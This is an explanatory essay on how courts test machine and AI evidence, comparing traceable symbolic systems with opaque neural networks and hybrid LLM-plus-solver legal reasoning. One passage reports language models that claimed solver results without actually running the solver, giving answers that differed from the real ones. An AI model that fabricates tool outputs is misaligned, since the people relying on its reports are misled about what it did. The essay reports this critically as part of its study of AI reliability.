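# Symbolic and Neural AI as Evidence in Court: Whether Traceable Reasoning Gives an Advantage

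## How courts test machine evidence, and what each kind of system can show them

Machine evidence is information that a device or computer program produces and that a party offers in court to prove a fact. Examples include breath-alcohol readings, GPS positions, facial-recognition matches and statistics about DNA samples. Roth's *Machine Testimony* notes that by the 1940s American courts were already struggling with blood tests and a device called the Drunk-O-Meter. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made such evidence harder to assess, because some programs now reach conclusions that even their makers cannot fully retrace. Lawyers and computer scientists disagree about how to address this. Some favour symbolic systems, which apply explicit rules and record each step. Others think courts can have other grounds for trusting a neural system, whose behaviour depends on numerical weights learned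 from data.

AI comes before a judge in two ways. In one, a party offers a program's output to prove something about the world. Gless, Lederer and Weigend's *AI-Based Evidence in Criminal Trials?* describes a Swiss driver whose car had repeatedly warned him that he was drowsy before a crash that injured someone. The accusation was based on the car's recorded warnings. The driver accepted a penalty order, so nobody had to prove at trial that the drowsiness detector worked.

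In the other kind of case, a person asks a court to set aside a decision that a program helped to make about them, such as one on parole or a benefit claim. *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence* (Baker and Hobart, 2025), a chapter of the manual on scientific evidence written for US judges, says judges should ask whether an algorithm, a human or a mixture of the two made the decision, and whether the record of it allows review and appeal. Evidence only has to be accurate enough to help settle a fact, but a decision has to rest on lawful grounds, so a court may strike it down even if the outcome was right.

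### How a court tests a human expert

In US federal courts, the testing starts before trial. In civil cases, a party who plans to call an expert must normally give the other side a written report containing all the expert's opinions and the facts or data behind them. In criminal cases, the government must, on request, let the defendant inspect documents and data that matter to the defence.

The judge then screens the testimony under Rule 702, the federal rule on expert evidence. Capra (2024), in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702*, tells how the current wording came about; he is the reporter of the committee that drafts these rules. The party offering the expert must now show that it is "more likely than not" that four conditions hold:

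- the expert's knowledge will help the judge or jury;
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- it comes from reliable principles and methods;
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

The committee stated the burden of proof explicitly because many courts had been letting juries weigh gaps in the basis for an expert's opinion, even though the rule already made those gaps a ground for exclusion. In its note, the committee also tells judges to obtain an estimate of a forensic method's error rate where possible.

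Rule 702 builds on *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, the 1993 Supreme Court decision that made trial judges responsible for screening scientific testimony. *Daubert* lists factors a judge may weigh: whether anyone has tested the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, its known or potential error rate, the standards that govern its use, and its general acceptance in the field. In 1999 the Court extended this duty to testimony from technical experts. A minority of states still use the older *Frye* test, under which judges consider only general acceptance.

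Last, the opposing lawyer cross-examines the expert, asking what she assumed, what she left out, and whether her answer would change if one of the facts were different. These hypothetical questions matter most for comparing programs. They also cost money to prepare. Gless and her co-authors say bluntly that in the United States each side shops for a friendly expert and a poor defendant may get none.

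In Germany's judge-led system, the court itself appoints the expert, who can test a device before trial and then answers questions from the judges and both parties. Unlike an American jury, the judges must write down which evidence convinced them and why. An appeal court will reverse their judgment if they do not explain its factual basis. Gless and colleagues argue that a German court could not simply adopt a drowsiness warning as its finding, because the judges could not rationally explain why they believed it.

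### Why these tests fit machines badly

Gless and her co-authors wrote an imaginary cross-examination of a BMW to show what questioning a machine would yield. The car can report where it was and that it sounded a warning, but not how or why its collision algorithm had changed since it left the factory, because nobody designed it to keep such a record.

Calling the programmer to testify helps less than one might expect. A programmer can describe the design in general terms, but the machine produces the reading in a particular case, and the programmer did not know that reading beforehand, as Roth points out in *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence*. The disclosure rules are also hard to apply. Baker and Hobart expect that when an expert relies on an AI output, parties will fight over whether the "data considered" includes the data developers used to train and test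 the program.

Cross-examination developed to deal with human failings: lying, vagueness, bad memory and mistaken perception. A machine has no dishonest character and does not forget, but Roth's *Machine Testimony* lists parallel "black box dangers". A machine's output can be false because of a design choice or a learned pattern, it can be imprecise or ambiguous, or it can rest on a wrong analysis of an event. Any of these can happen without anyone lying and without anyone in the courtroom being aware of it.

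American courts have mostly decided that the rule against hearsay does not cover machine output. Hearsay is a statement made outside court and offered to prove that what it asserts is true, and the law distrusts it largely because nobody can cross-examine the absent speaker. In the leading case, *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado*, Border Patrol agents had arrested a man at night near the Mexican border, and he insisted that he had still been in Mexico. An agent had recorded GPS coordinates, and prosecutors showed the jury a Google Earth image with a digital tack at those coordinates, north of the border. Writing for a federal appeals court, Kozinski (2015) held that a tack placed by hand would have been classic hearsay, but that one placed by the program was not, because the rule covers only what a person asserts. For the same reason, the defendant's constitutional right to confront witnesses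 did not apply. Five other federal appeals courts had already taken this view of machine statements, though a Delaware court excluded MapQuest driving estimates as hearsay in 2008.

The trial record did not show how the tack had got onto the map, so the appeal judges typed the coordinates into Google Earth themselves and got an identical tack. This was a sensible way to find out whether a person or a program had placed it, but it could not show that the tack was in the right place, because a program with a faulty map would make the same mistake each time.

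Kozinski places accuracy under the rules on authentication, which require a party to show that an item is what the party claims it is. In the opinion, he reads those rules as requiring proof that the machine is reliable and correctly calibrated. The court never had to apply that standard, because the defendant had raised only a hearsay objection. Gless and her co-authors doubt that the rules require that much. On their reading, a party can authenticate data by showing that the device collected them, without showing that it measured correctly.

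Courts admit some other machine evidence even more easily. They accept a till receipt without hearing from the cashier because it comes from a routine business process. Edward Cheng, an evidence scholar, complains in Vanderbilt University's *How to cross examine a machine in court* (2019) that the other side then has no equivalent of cross-examination to test such records. Roth, in *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law*, classes machine output as a neglected kind of evidence, along with information conveyed by animals and the statements of absent speakers.

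Rule 702 could fill much of this gap, but it governs only witnesses. If a human expert presents the machine's result, the judge can examine the method, although Roth warns that such experts often just read out what the machine produced. If no expert appears, the output may only have to be authenticated. Proposed Rule 707, a draft federal rule, is meant to fix this.

### One claim, two kinds of system

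AI research has been split between symbolic and neural systems almost from the start. After the field's first conference, in 1956, one camp worked on symbols and problem solving, and the other on pattern recognition and learning. Their programs behave differently, as a small legal question illustrates.

Suppose a claimant has six years to sue. The period began on 1 April 2018 and was suspended for 14 months. The claimant files on 3 March 2025. Is the claim in time?

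A symbolic system is a program that reaches conclusions by applying explicit, readable rules to stated facts. It can print a trace, the record of each rule applied and each fact used on the way:

1. *Rule:* the period ends six years after it begins. *Fact:* it began on 1 April 2018. *Result:* it would end on 1 April 2024.
2. *Rule:* a suspension postpones the end by its own length. *Fact:* the suspension lasted 14 months. *Result:* the period ends on 1 June 2025.
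3. *Rule:* a claim is in time if the claimant files on or before the end date. *Fact:* the claimant filed on 3 March 2025. *Result:* the claim is in time.

(Some legal systems count the first day and some do not. That moves the end date by a day and changes nothing here.)

Suppose the opponent now proves that the suspension lasted only 10 months. Step 1 is unchanged, but step 2 now gives 1 February 2025, which makes the claim 30 days late at step 3. Both sides can see that the result changed because of one fact in step 2. The opponent can also work out from the trace that any suspension shorter than 11 months and two days defeats the claim. A good cross-examiner tries to get the same kind of information from a human expert.

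The trace has limits that are easy to miss because it looks tidy. The program took the figure of 14 months from whoever typed it in, and that figure could be wrong. A programmer may also have misread the statute, which might allow suspensions only in certain circumstances, and every trace would then repeat the misreading. Roth's category of output that is false by design covers rule systems as well. But the trace makes the misreading visible, so a lawyer who knows the statute has a chance of spotting it.

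A neural system is a program whose behaviour is stored in numerical weights learned from data. Its developers never write the rule on suspensions. They turn past claims into numbers, say *x*₁ for the start date, *x*₂ for the months of suspension and *x*₃ for the filing date, and supply thousands of claims whose outcomes they know. Each unit of the network multiplies the inputs by its own weights, adds a constant *b*, and passes the total through a fixed curve *g*:

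*h* = *g*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃ + *b*)

A final unit combines all the *h* values into a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the scores match the known outcomes. For the claim above, the network might return 0.94, which counts as in time because it is over 0.5.

Changing the 14 to a 10 might lower the score to 0.2. That answer is correct, but nobody can point to the step where the shorter suspension made the difference, because *x*₂ feeds every unit and all the *h* values change together. With only three inputs, a patient mathematician could work out how the network reached its score, but networks in real use can have billions of weights.

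The opponent can still test the network by rerunning it with 13 months, 12, 11 and so on, and seeing where the score crosses 0.5. If the score is already below 0.5 at 13 months, when the claim would still be in time, she has found an error without reading the network's weights. Roth proposes that litigants get this kind of access before trial, and compares it to putting hypotheticals to a human expert.

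Counting months does not require a neural network. Courts meet neural systems in tasks for which nobody has written adequate rules, such as matching a face in a blurred photograph, and those tasks may have no good symbolic alternative. The month-counting example still shows how the two kinds of system differ under Rule 702. Experts can test either kind and measure its error rate without examining its internal workings. The rule's last condition, reliable application to the facts of the case, is harder to meet with an average. Baker and Hobart report the FBI's figure that its facial-recognition system found the right person 86% of the time when a search could return fifty candidates, but that does not establish whether it was right about a particular defendant. Gless and her co-authors think experts can explain how a rule-based device got from data to result, but often cannot do so for a device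 that learned its task.

### Transparent, interpretable, faithful, auditable

Arguments about AI evidence often use these four words interchangeably. A system is *transparent* if the parties can inspect its code, data and settings. It is *interpretable* if its makers built it so that a person can follow how the inputs produce the output. A system can have either property without the other. Publishing every weight of the network above would make it fully transparent, but a reader would learn almost nothing about suspensions. The three rules would still be interpretable to their owner if they were kept as a trade secret, even though the opposing party would see only the words "in time".

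An explanation is *faithful* if it reports what actually produced the output. The numbered trace is faithful because the program reached its answer by taking those steps. Suppose a vendor adds a second program to the network to explain its output, and it prints, "In time, because a 14-month suspension extended the period." This is a post-hoc explanation, meaning that a separate method produces it afterwards. The explanation is legally sound, but it is unfaithful if the network's weights respond almost entirely to the filing date, and a judge could not tell that from reading it.

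A system is *auditable* if its records let an outsider reproduce and check an output. This depends more on record-keeping than on the type of program. A neural network is auditable if its owner froze the weights and logged the inputs, but a rule system is not if its owner overwrites the rules whenever the law changes and keeps no old versions. Devices that modify themselves in use are the hardest to audit. Gless and colleagues note that cars normally do not store everything their sensors pick up, so an expert with full access to the code may have no recorded inputs to run it on.

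None of the four words means "accurate". Learning how accurate a system is requires *validation*, which means measuring its errors on test cases with known answers. In *Artificial Intelligence as Evidence*, Grimm, Grossman and Cormack (2021) distinguish validity, how accurately a system does its job, from reliability, how consistently it does so in similar circumstances. Rule 702 uses "reliable" more loosely, so lawyers and engineers can misunderstand each other.

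Much of the software that courts see is ordinary measuring or statistical code, rather than a rule system of the kind shown above or a neural network. Examples include the code in breath-alcohol machines and in probabilistic genotyping, which computes how strongly a mixed DNA sample supports the claim that a given person contributed to it. People write this code and can read it, but it does not set out a chain of reasons. A software expert who reviewed the code of one breath tester, the Alcotest 7110, documented 19,500 errors, nine of which he thought could affect a reading. Roth reports that the court ordered changes for the future but admitted the readings, partly because the expert could not say with reasonable certainty that the errors had caused a false result in the case at hand. His review identified errors that might affect readings in general, but did not show whether any had affected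 the defendant's breath sample.

There are five main positions on how courts should treat machine evidence. Defenders of symbolic reasoning argue that a court can check a trace line by line, whether it comes from rules alone or from rules combined with a neural network. A stricter camp would exclude any system that nobody can explain, however well it performs. Others would treat a program like any other instrument and judge it by its measured errors under conditions close to those of the case. Some expect neural systems to produce their own explanations that are good enough for a court to test. Advocates of access argue that no property of a system helps a party much if that party is not allowed to examine the system.

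## The case for symbolic reasoning, alone or combined with neural networks

A judge who rejects a late claim has to state the rule on time limits, find when the period began and ended, and show that the rule, applied to those dates, requires rejection. The losing party can argue that the judge used the wrong rule, that a date is wrong, or that the conclusion does not follow. Researchers in AI and law base their case for symbolic systems on this. Such a system also works from rules and facts to a conclusion, so its trace lets the losing party challenge the result in the same ways. The trace is also faithful, so she is disputing the reasons that actually produced the result. A neural network may be right more often but still give her nothing specific to dispute.

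*A Path Towards Legal Autonomy* (Constant, Westermann and colleagues, 2024) argues that if an AI-driven device harms someone who then sues the manufacturer, the manufacturer will have to defend itself by explaining each step of legal reasoning behind the device's decision. If the device runs on a deep neural network, the paper says, the manufacturer can only attempt an analysis afterwards, which may be inconclusive. This is slightly overstated, because a carmaker can prove that its car stopped at a red light without explaining how the car decided to stop. The argument is stronger when the decision is itself a legal one, such as who is a citizen or how much tax someone owes.

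### A statute written as a program

The best-known attempt to build such a system dates from 1983, when a group at Imperial College London translated much of the British Nationality Act 1981 into Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of facts and "if" rules. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) explain in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* that they chose the Act partly because it was fairly self-contained and court decisions had not yet complicated it.

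Section 1(1) of the Act covers children born in the United Kingdom. In plain words, the program's rule for it runs like this. Person X becomes a citizen on date D, under section 1(1), if:

- X's place of birth is the United Kingdom;
- X's date of birth is D;
- D is no earlier than 1 January 1983, when the Act took effect;
- on D, X had a parent who was a British citizen or was settled in the country.

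X and D are blanks that the program fills in for each case. Other rules define the terms in this one, for example that a mother or father is a parent.

In the group's published example, a user asks whether Peter was a citizen on 16 January 1984. Prolog works backwards from the conclusion that he was. It looks for a rule that would yield that conclusion, tries to establish each of the rule's conditions, and asks the user about any condition that no rule or stored fact settles. The user answers that Peter was born in the United Kingdom on 3 May 1983. The program then asks who his father is. Instead of answering, the user types "why", and the program prints the chain of rules behind the question: a father is a parent, and a parent who was a citizen on that day would make Peter a citizen too. The user names William and answers more questions about him, and the program confirms that Peter is a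 citizen under section 1(1). If the user types "how", the program shows the rule it applied and the four findings that satisfied it. Typing "how 2" explains the second finding in the same way.

A trace like this would be useful to a cross-examiner. But one of the program's questions about William was whether he had the right of abode under the Immigration Act 1971, which is a legal conclusion under a different statute, and the program accepted the user's "yes". The trace shows that answer, so an opponent can contest it, but it gives no reasons for it.

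Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages in two months without a lawyer's help. The group estimated that the complete Act would take about 500 rules. They tried the program on only a limited number of real and invented people and never meant it to become a working system.

Statutes often state a general rule in one place and its exceptions in another. Section 11(1) of the Act made certain people citizens on the day it took effect, "subject to" section 11(2), which excludes some of them. In Prolog, the group added to the general rule the condition that section 11(2) does not prevent the person from becoming a citizen. This works, but if Parliament adds an exception in a later section, a programmer has to edit the old rule.

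In 2021, Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko published Catala, a language that handles exceptions more directly. They designed it for statutes that amount to calculations, such as tax and benefit law. A programmer writes the general rule as a default and each exception as a separate piece of code, next to the passage of the statute that it translates, so a lawyer can compare the code with the statute one paragraph at a time. In the time-limit example, the six-year period would be the default and the suspension an exception to it. If the exception's condition holds, its result replaces the default. If two exceptions apply and neither has priority, the program stops with an error instead of silently applying one. However, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) observe in *Law And Order* that work of this type still relies largely on people translating the law by hand.

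### Where translation becomes interpretation

A programmer who writes a statute as code has to decide what the statute means, and sometimes does so without noticing. The Imperial College group encountered this with section 1(2), which covers newborn babies found abandoned in the United Kingdom. The law treats such a baby as born there to a qualifying parent unless someone shows otherwise.

In Prolog, "not" usually means "the program cannot prove it". That suits ordinary exceptions, because a court will normally assume that an exception does not apply if nobody can show that it does. It causes an error when nobody can identify a baby's parents. The Act treats such a baby as a citizen unless the contrary is shown. The program cannot prove that either parent was a citizen or settled, so it concludes that neither was. That conclusion counts as showing the contrary, and the baby is denied citizenship.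 Sergot and colleagues saw that this reversed the Act's intended result. They rewrote the rule so that the parents' status comes up only once both parents are known, and the user then supplies it. If they had missed the problem, the program would have produced a complete and readable trace with the wrong answer for every such baby.

They also had to choose the date on which an abandoned baby becomes a citizen. They thought the wording pointed to the date of birth, but nobody is likely to know that date, so they used the day someone found the baby. No proof can settle a choice like this. A mathematician can show that a theorem follows from its axioms, but the group wrote that "there is no correspondingly rigorous way to justify the axioms themselves".

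The rules in a symbolic system are someone's interpretation of the law, possibly a programmer's. A court should treat those rules as it would a lawyer's argument about what the statute means. Readable code can do great harm if nobody checks it, as Britain's Horizon accounting software and Australia's Robodebt welfare-debt scheme showed.

Some statutory terms cannot be translated into formal rules. The Nationality Act refers to "good character", "reasonable excuse" and "sufficient knowledge of English" without defining them. Lawyers call such terms open-textured. Constant and colleagues point out that legislators often choose them deliberately, to leave room for interpretation as circumstances change. A program can ask the user whether the term applies, or it can use rules of thumb drawn from earlier cases, which will not cover every new one. The Imperial College group preferred a qualified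 answer, such as "Peter is a citizen if he is of good character".

This handles the problem honestly and shows the court exactly what it still has to decide. In many trials, however, that remaining question is the only thing in dispute. A program might correctly work out that a driver must pay if he failed to take reasonable care, but the parties would still disagree about whether he had failed to take it.

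Rules are no use for recognising a face or a voice either. In *Symbols and Neurons*, a review of 273 studies that combine symbolic methods with neural networks, Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano (2026) describe the early symbolic systems as traceable but brittle in noisy surroundings, and neural networks as far better at recognising patterns in raw data. If a rule depends on whether the man in a photograph is the defendant, a witness or a neural network has to identify him before the rule can be applied.

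### Modelling the evidence

Programs like the one for the Nationality Act take the facts as given, but at most trials the parties dispute the facts. Researchers have therefore built formal models of how evidence supports a claim. These models use arguments, scenarios or Bayesian networks, and sometimes a mixture.

A model of arguments records which argument attacks which. Suppose a witness says she saw the defendant outside a shop at nine o'clock. The defence replies that she was not wearing her glasses, and the prosecution produces an optician's record showing that she does not need them at that distance. In the simplest version of a model that Phan Minh Dung published in 1995, an argument stands if every argument attacking it is defeated by an argument that stands. Nothing attacks the optician's record, so it stands and defeats the point about the glasses, and the sighting stands too. If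 a judge excludes the record, the sighting falls. Each side can see what it has to attack, but the model gives arguments no weights, so it cannot show whether three weak arguments outweigh a strong one.

A scenario is an account of events from motive to aftermath. The modeller sets out rival scenarios and compares how much of the evidence each one explains and which of its events have no evidence behind them. This is close to how people naturally think about a crime, and it exposes gaps. However, a good story can persuade people on thin evidence. Some researchers guard against this by attaching arguments for and against each event in the story.

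Bayesian networks do use numbers. They rest on a rule for updating the odds that a claim *H* is true after learning a piece of evidence *E*:

odds of *H* after *E* = odds of *H* before *E* × *P*(*E* if *H* is true) / *P*(*E* if *H* is false)

Say the odds that a suspect committed a burglary start at 1 to 100. Investigators find a shoe print of a type that the suspect would leave with probability 0.9 and somebody else with probability 0.01. The ratio of these probabilities is 90, so the odds become 0.9 to 1. A witness whose description is five times as likely if the suspect is guilty raises them to 4.5 to 1, or a probability of about 82%. The defence then proves that a tenth of other people would have worn that type of shoe. The ratio for the print drops from 90 to 9, and the final probability drops to about 31%.

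Multiplying like this is valid only if the two pieces of evidence are independent. If the witness had already heard about the shoe print, the calculation would partly count the same evidence twice. A Bayesian network deals with such dependence by showing each claim and piece of evidence as a point and each influence between them as an arrow, so the opponent can look for a missing arrow. The network is as open to challenge as a trace and has the same weakness, because the 0.01 for the shoe print was somebody's estimate.

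Constant and colleagues combine this approach with a rule system in a small proof of principle. A language model helps turn an article of the California Vehicle Code into a path of legal conditions, which a Bayesian network uses to infer whether a self-driving car may start its engine.

### Language models as translators

Formalising law by hand is expensive. According to Han and colleagues, the US tax authority's Direct File system cost at least $16 million and took more than two years to build. Many researchers now hope that large language models, neural networks trained on huge amounts of text, can translate law into formal language.

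In the usual hybrid, a neural language model reads a description of the case and translates it into logical facts. Given the sentence "Alice earned $50,000 in 2017", for example, the model records an income event with her name, the amount and a date. A solver, an ordinary symbolic program, then does all the legal inference and arithmetic, applying the coded rules to these facts to calculate the tax.

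Most recent tests use a dataset called SARA, which contains nine sections of the US tax code and 376 invented cases. Its makers edited the sections to remove ambiguity, and they translated everything into Prolog by hand. Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, used the 100 cases that ask for an amount of tax, and counted an answer as correct only if it was right to the dollar. They got these results with OpenAI's GPT-5:

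| Method | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model calculates the tax itself | 76 | 24 | 0 |
| The model calculates twice, and an answer counts only if both match | 73 | 9 | 18 |
| The model translates the statutes and the facts, and the solver calculates | 53 | 13 | 34 |
| People translate the statutes, the model translates the facts with five similar cases as a guide, and the solver calculates | 86 | 9 | 5 |

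Adding a solver was not enough to make GPT-5 more accurate. When the model also had to translate the statutes, it got 23 fewer cases right, although it also got fewer wrong, because a program that fails to run gives no answer. An older OpenAI model, o3, did better with this method than without it (75 correct against 56). The best result needed statutes that people had already translated. Calculating twice reduced GPT-5's wrong answers to nine without a solver, so the best hybrid added only more correct answers and a trace.

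Jurayj and colleagues particularly emphasize the trace. A language model can also write out its reasoning, but they argue that this text is less dependably linked to the model's answer than a program is to its result, so the text can badly mislead a reader.

The best result has a limitation that matters in court, because SARA's correct answers come from running its makers' own Prolog translation of the law. A system given the same translation can therefore misread only the facts on this test, not the law, even if the translation is doubtful.

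Some models may also have seen SARA during training. To check this, Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026) mixed original SARA cases with lightly reworded copies in *Reasoners or Translators?* and asked models to pick out the originals. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored about 90% after a correction for guessing. The team therefore made new versions of SARA by changing the numbers in the statutes, the cases or both.

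On yes-or-no questions that involve sums, GPT-5 fell from 98% correct to 73% when it answered directly and both had changed. When it only translated the facts for a Prolog solver, it scored 95% before and after. Memorised answers may not explain the whole fall, because the false claims in the new cases differ from the right amount by only 1% to 5%, and a model that calculates roughly will miss that. The solver's advantage mostly held on questions that ask for an amount of tax, although o4-mini dropped from 85% to 70% even with the solver.

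Direct answers were more accurate on questions that needed no calculation, such as whether somebody counts as a dependant. GPT-5 got 90% of these right when it answered directly and 81% when it used Prolog. A solver helps with long calculations, but when the difficulty lies in understanding the facts, translating them into logic adds another chance to make a mistake. This is a problem for courts, because the disputes they hear are rarely about arithmetic.

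Other teams have tried to do without hand-coded rules. In *On Verifiable Legal Reasoning*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2025) tested a system in which language models also build the formal version of the law, using 96 of the SARA tax cases. Kordjamshidi and colleagues report that its answers came within 10% of the correct tax, a wider margin than a tax office would accept, in 78% to 88% of cases, depending on the model.

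Han and colleagues got much further in October 2026 by starting from tax forms. Their system turns each box on a form into a small function in Lean, a language for writing programs and proofs that a computer can check. It then runs the functions on sample returns whose correct values are known. If a box comes out wrong, a language model rewrites that function and the system runs it again. Once all the samples come out right, the researchers stop changing the program and test it on new returns written by accountants.

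With GPT-6 as the language model, the program filled in every box correctly on all the test returns for 2024 and 2025. When GPT-6 worked out the 2025 returns directly, with access to the web, it got 66% of them right. Judging by the percentages, the two 2025 figures are based on slightly different numbers of returns, but that could not explain such a large gap. The improvement seems to come mostly from writing a program at all. Repairing one box at a time made little difference for GPT-6, which also reached 100% with ordinary debugging for 2025 and at the first attempt for 2024. Claude Opus 5.5 did worse with the box-by-box method in 2025 than with ordinary debugging (85% against 95%).

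When these programs are wrong, they tend to be wrong for everyone in the same position. GPT-5.5's 2024 program had a mistake in line 35a, which computes the refund, so it failed on every return with a refund due. The error is serious, but a taxpayer's accountant could find it by following the calculation from box to box.

The perfect test scores do not prove that the program is correct for every taxpayer. The 51 test returns exercised about 73% of its branches, the alternative paths it takes in different circumstances, so an unusual return might follow an untested path. The program also follows the tax authority's instructions, which interpret the statute and carry less legal authority than the statute itself. If a taxpayer argues that the instructions misstate the law, showing that the program follows them faithfully does not answer that argument.

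### What the trace leaves out

The trace of a hybrid system begins only after the language model has finished translating the documents for the solver. It can show that the solver used the fact "Tom is Alice's dependant", but not what in the documents led the model to produce that fact. The trace is faithful to the solver's reasoning, but the translation is as opaque as any other output of a neural network.

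The parties are still better off than with an answer alone, because they can read the facts and often know whether they are true. A mother of two will notice if the facts list only one child. Mistakes in the notation are harder to spot. In SARA's version of Prolog, the "agent" of a payment is the person who pays, but the "agent" of a son relationship is the child. If the model swaps parent and child, the program may run normally and calculate the tax from the wrong family relationships.

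Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, studied such errors in real confidentiality agreements. Given a clause and a statement, the system had to decide whether the clause implied the statement, contradicted it or left it open. Five language models translated the texts into logic, and a solver then gave the answer. Accuracy ranged from 42% to 75%. These models are weaker than the best ones now available, so the types of error are more informative than the rates:

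- Some translations contained premises that the contract did not. For a clause about returning materials on request, a model added assumptions about permissions and about duties that continue after the contract ends.
- Some models wrote code that did not run. With the weakest model, 29% of the outputs were still unusable after three rounds of corrections.
- When the researchers told the models to run the solver and report its answer, the models sometimes reported an answer without running it, and the real solver gave a different one. This happened in 15% of cases with the best-behaved model and in over half with the worst.

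A party who receives a "formal proof" from a language model should therefore ask for the solver's own log.

Legal language partly explains the invented premises. Before the experiment, the researchers rechecked 400 examples that other people had labelled, asking whether each conclusion followed strictly from the words of the clause. In 71 cases, a conclusion labelled as implied depended on an unstated assumption. One clause, for instance, lets the recipient use information only for the purpose for which the other side disclosed it. Most readers would take this to mean the purposes stated in the agreement, but the clause does not say so. The researchers' own two annotators agreed on only 81% of the labels. A model has to add some assumptions to reach conclusions that any lawyer would draw, but if it adds them freely, it will read terms into the contract that are not there.

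Translating the logic back into English can catch some mistakes. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) applies this method to Texas statutes. The system translates a rule into logic, the logic into English, and that English into logic again, then compares the two logical versions. If they differ, there was an error in translation. But if the first translation drops a condition, the English and the second logical version will lack it too, so the two logical versions will match and the error will go undetected.

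It is not even clear how much ordinary people gain from traces like these. Stan and colleagues found that 45% of the studies in their review describe hybrids, but that very few test explanations on people.

### Checking an answer without trusting its source

In the hybrids above, the symbolic part does the reasoning. A bolder proposal uses it only to check answers. Many problems are hard to solve but easy to check. Finding the two prime factors of a very long number could take a computer years, while multiplying them together takes an instant. An opaque system can therefore search for an answer by any method, as long as it also delivers a certificate, a record detailed enough for a small symbolic program to verify. This checker tests every step against fixed rules and rejects the certificate if any step fails. People can then rely on the answer without understanding the system that found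 it, provided they trust the checker, which can be short enough for experts to inspect, and make sure that it checked the right statement. In November 2026 the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, certified a proof of the hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic had found the proof with its model Claude and released it as 17 million lines of Lean.

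Han and colleagues tried something similar on tax forms. They randomly chose 50 boxes for which Claude Opus 5.5 had written code, and used an AI coding tool to look for a proof that each function always gives the same result as the reference code. The tool proved this for 43 of them. For the other seven, it found inputs that produced different results. Opus 5.5 had made a mistake in six of these cases. In the seventh, the reference was wrong, because it gave some widowed taxpayers a benefit of $400,000 when the instructions allowed $200,000. If Opus 5.5 had made the same mistake, the proof would have succeeded despite the error.

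In a legal dispute, the certificate would list the rules and facts used and each step from them to the conclusion. A neural network could search thousands of provisions for a tax exemption, and the checker would confirm that the listed facts satisfy the exemption's conditions. The court would not need to know how the network found the exemption, just as it does not need to know how a lawyer thought of an argument.

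In *Reasonable Machines*, a research manifesto that reports no experiments, Benzmüller and Lomfeld (2020) propose a looser version of this for decisions in general. An opaque system makes the decision, and a separate symbolic layer searches encoded legal and ethical rules for reasons that justify it. They compare this to a person who acts on intuition and finds reasons later. In their view, the original impulse can be disregarded if the reasons meet society's standards.

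That is reasonable for a tax bill, which is right or wrong however it was calculated. It is riskier where an official has discretion. Suppose a network rejects a licence application because of the applicant's postcode, and the symbolic layer then finds that she forgot to sign one page, which the office normally overlooks. The missing signature is a valid legal reason and would pass any checker, but it is not why the network rejected her, and it hides the reason she could have complained about.

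Certificates also depend on agreed starting points. A mathematical proof can begin from axioms that mathematicians accept, but a legal derivation begins from claims about what happened, which no checker can derive from rules. If a clerk copied the 14-month suspension in the time-limit example from the wrong letter, every later step would still pass the check. A digital signature can show that nobody has altered a document since it was signed, but not that the document was true. Similarly, if a neural network identifies the man in a photograph as the defendant, a symbolic program can verify everything that follows from the match, but not the match itself. The parties can test that only by looking at the photograph and other evidence, or by finding out how often the network gets such matches wrong.

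## The case for excluding systems that nobody can explain

When a neural network matches the defendant to a face in a photograph and nobody can explain how, a judge could exclude the match. DeVito and Jurs (2025), in *Scientific Models and Computer Tiers*, argue that judges should exclude evidence from any system whose workings nobody can explain, even if it has performed very well in tests. Garrett and Rudin (2024), in *The Right to a Glass Box*, want a similar rule in criminal cases, but they would accept a program that learned from data as long as a person can follow how it reaches its answers, and some programs of that kind are short enough to fit on an index card.

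### An expert who cannot give reasons

The law professors DeVito and Jurs begin with an imaginary criminal trial. An expert gives a damaging opinion, and the defence lawyer asks her to explain the steps that led to it. She can't explain them, name the factors that mattered most, or say why she thinks the opinion is correct. She can say only that she trained for this work and that nobody has ever found her wrong. A judge applying *Daubert* would exclude her testimony, because the Supreme Court has held that judges need not admit an opinion whose only link to the data is the expert's own word.

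A second expert then gives the same opinion, and when the lawyer asks for his reasons, he points to a computer. DeVito and Jurs see no reason to treat him better than the first. If "trust me" is not good enough from an expert, it should not become good enough because he is repeating a computer's output.

They require a system to be not only transparent but also explainable, by which they mean that the court has enough information to understand how the input leads to the output. They sort machine evidence into three tiers accordingly:

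- *Tier one* systems are open and explainable, and judges should admit their results in the ordinary way. Laboratory drug tests belong here.
- *Tier two* systems could be explained, but their owners keep the code secret. The main example is software for analysing DNA mixtures. Judges should admit the results only if the owner discloses the code and data.
- *Tier three* systems are opaque by nature, as many neural networks are. Judges should exclude their results.

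The standard drug test shows what DeVito and Jurs want from a method, because an expert can explain every step to a jury with ordinary chemistry. An instrument turns an unknown powder into vapour and sends it down a long, coated tube. Different compounds cling to the coating for different lengths of time, so they come out one after another. A detector then bombards each compound with electrons and sorts the resulting charged particles by mass, and an analyst compares the pattern with those of known drugs.

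The defence can also learn from the chemistry where the test fails. The test cannot distinguish ephedrine from pseudoephedrine, because the two contain the same atoms in a different spatial arrangement. A lawyer whose client had one but is accused of having the other therefore knows to ask whether the test can tell them apart. Finding such failures is the main practical benefit of understanding a method, and a list of past successes does not provide this benefit.

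An earlier article by Jurs and DeVito, *Machines Like Me* (2024), tied admissibility to how opaque the computing method is. It also proposed that judges tell jurors that AI evidence is only one part of the case and only as good as the method behind it.

### What a good test score can hide

DeVito and Jurs argue that validation is not enough to justify admitting a system that nobody can explain. They imagine another expert, who says she identified a drug by "science magic" and, when the judge presses her, adds that her magic gave the right answer in 98% of tests. They would still exclude her testimony.

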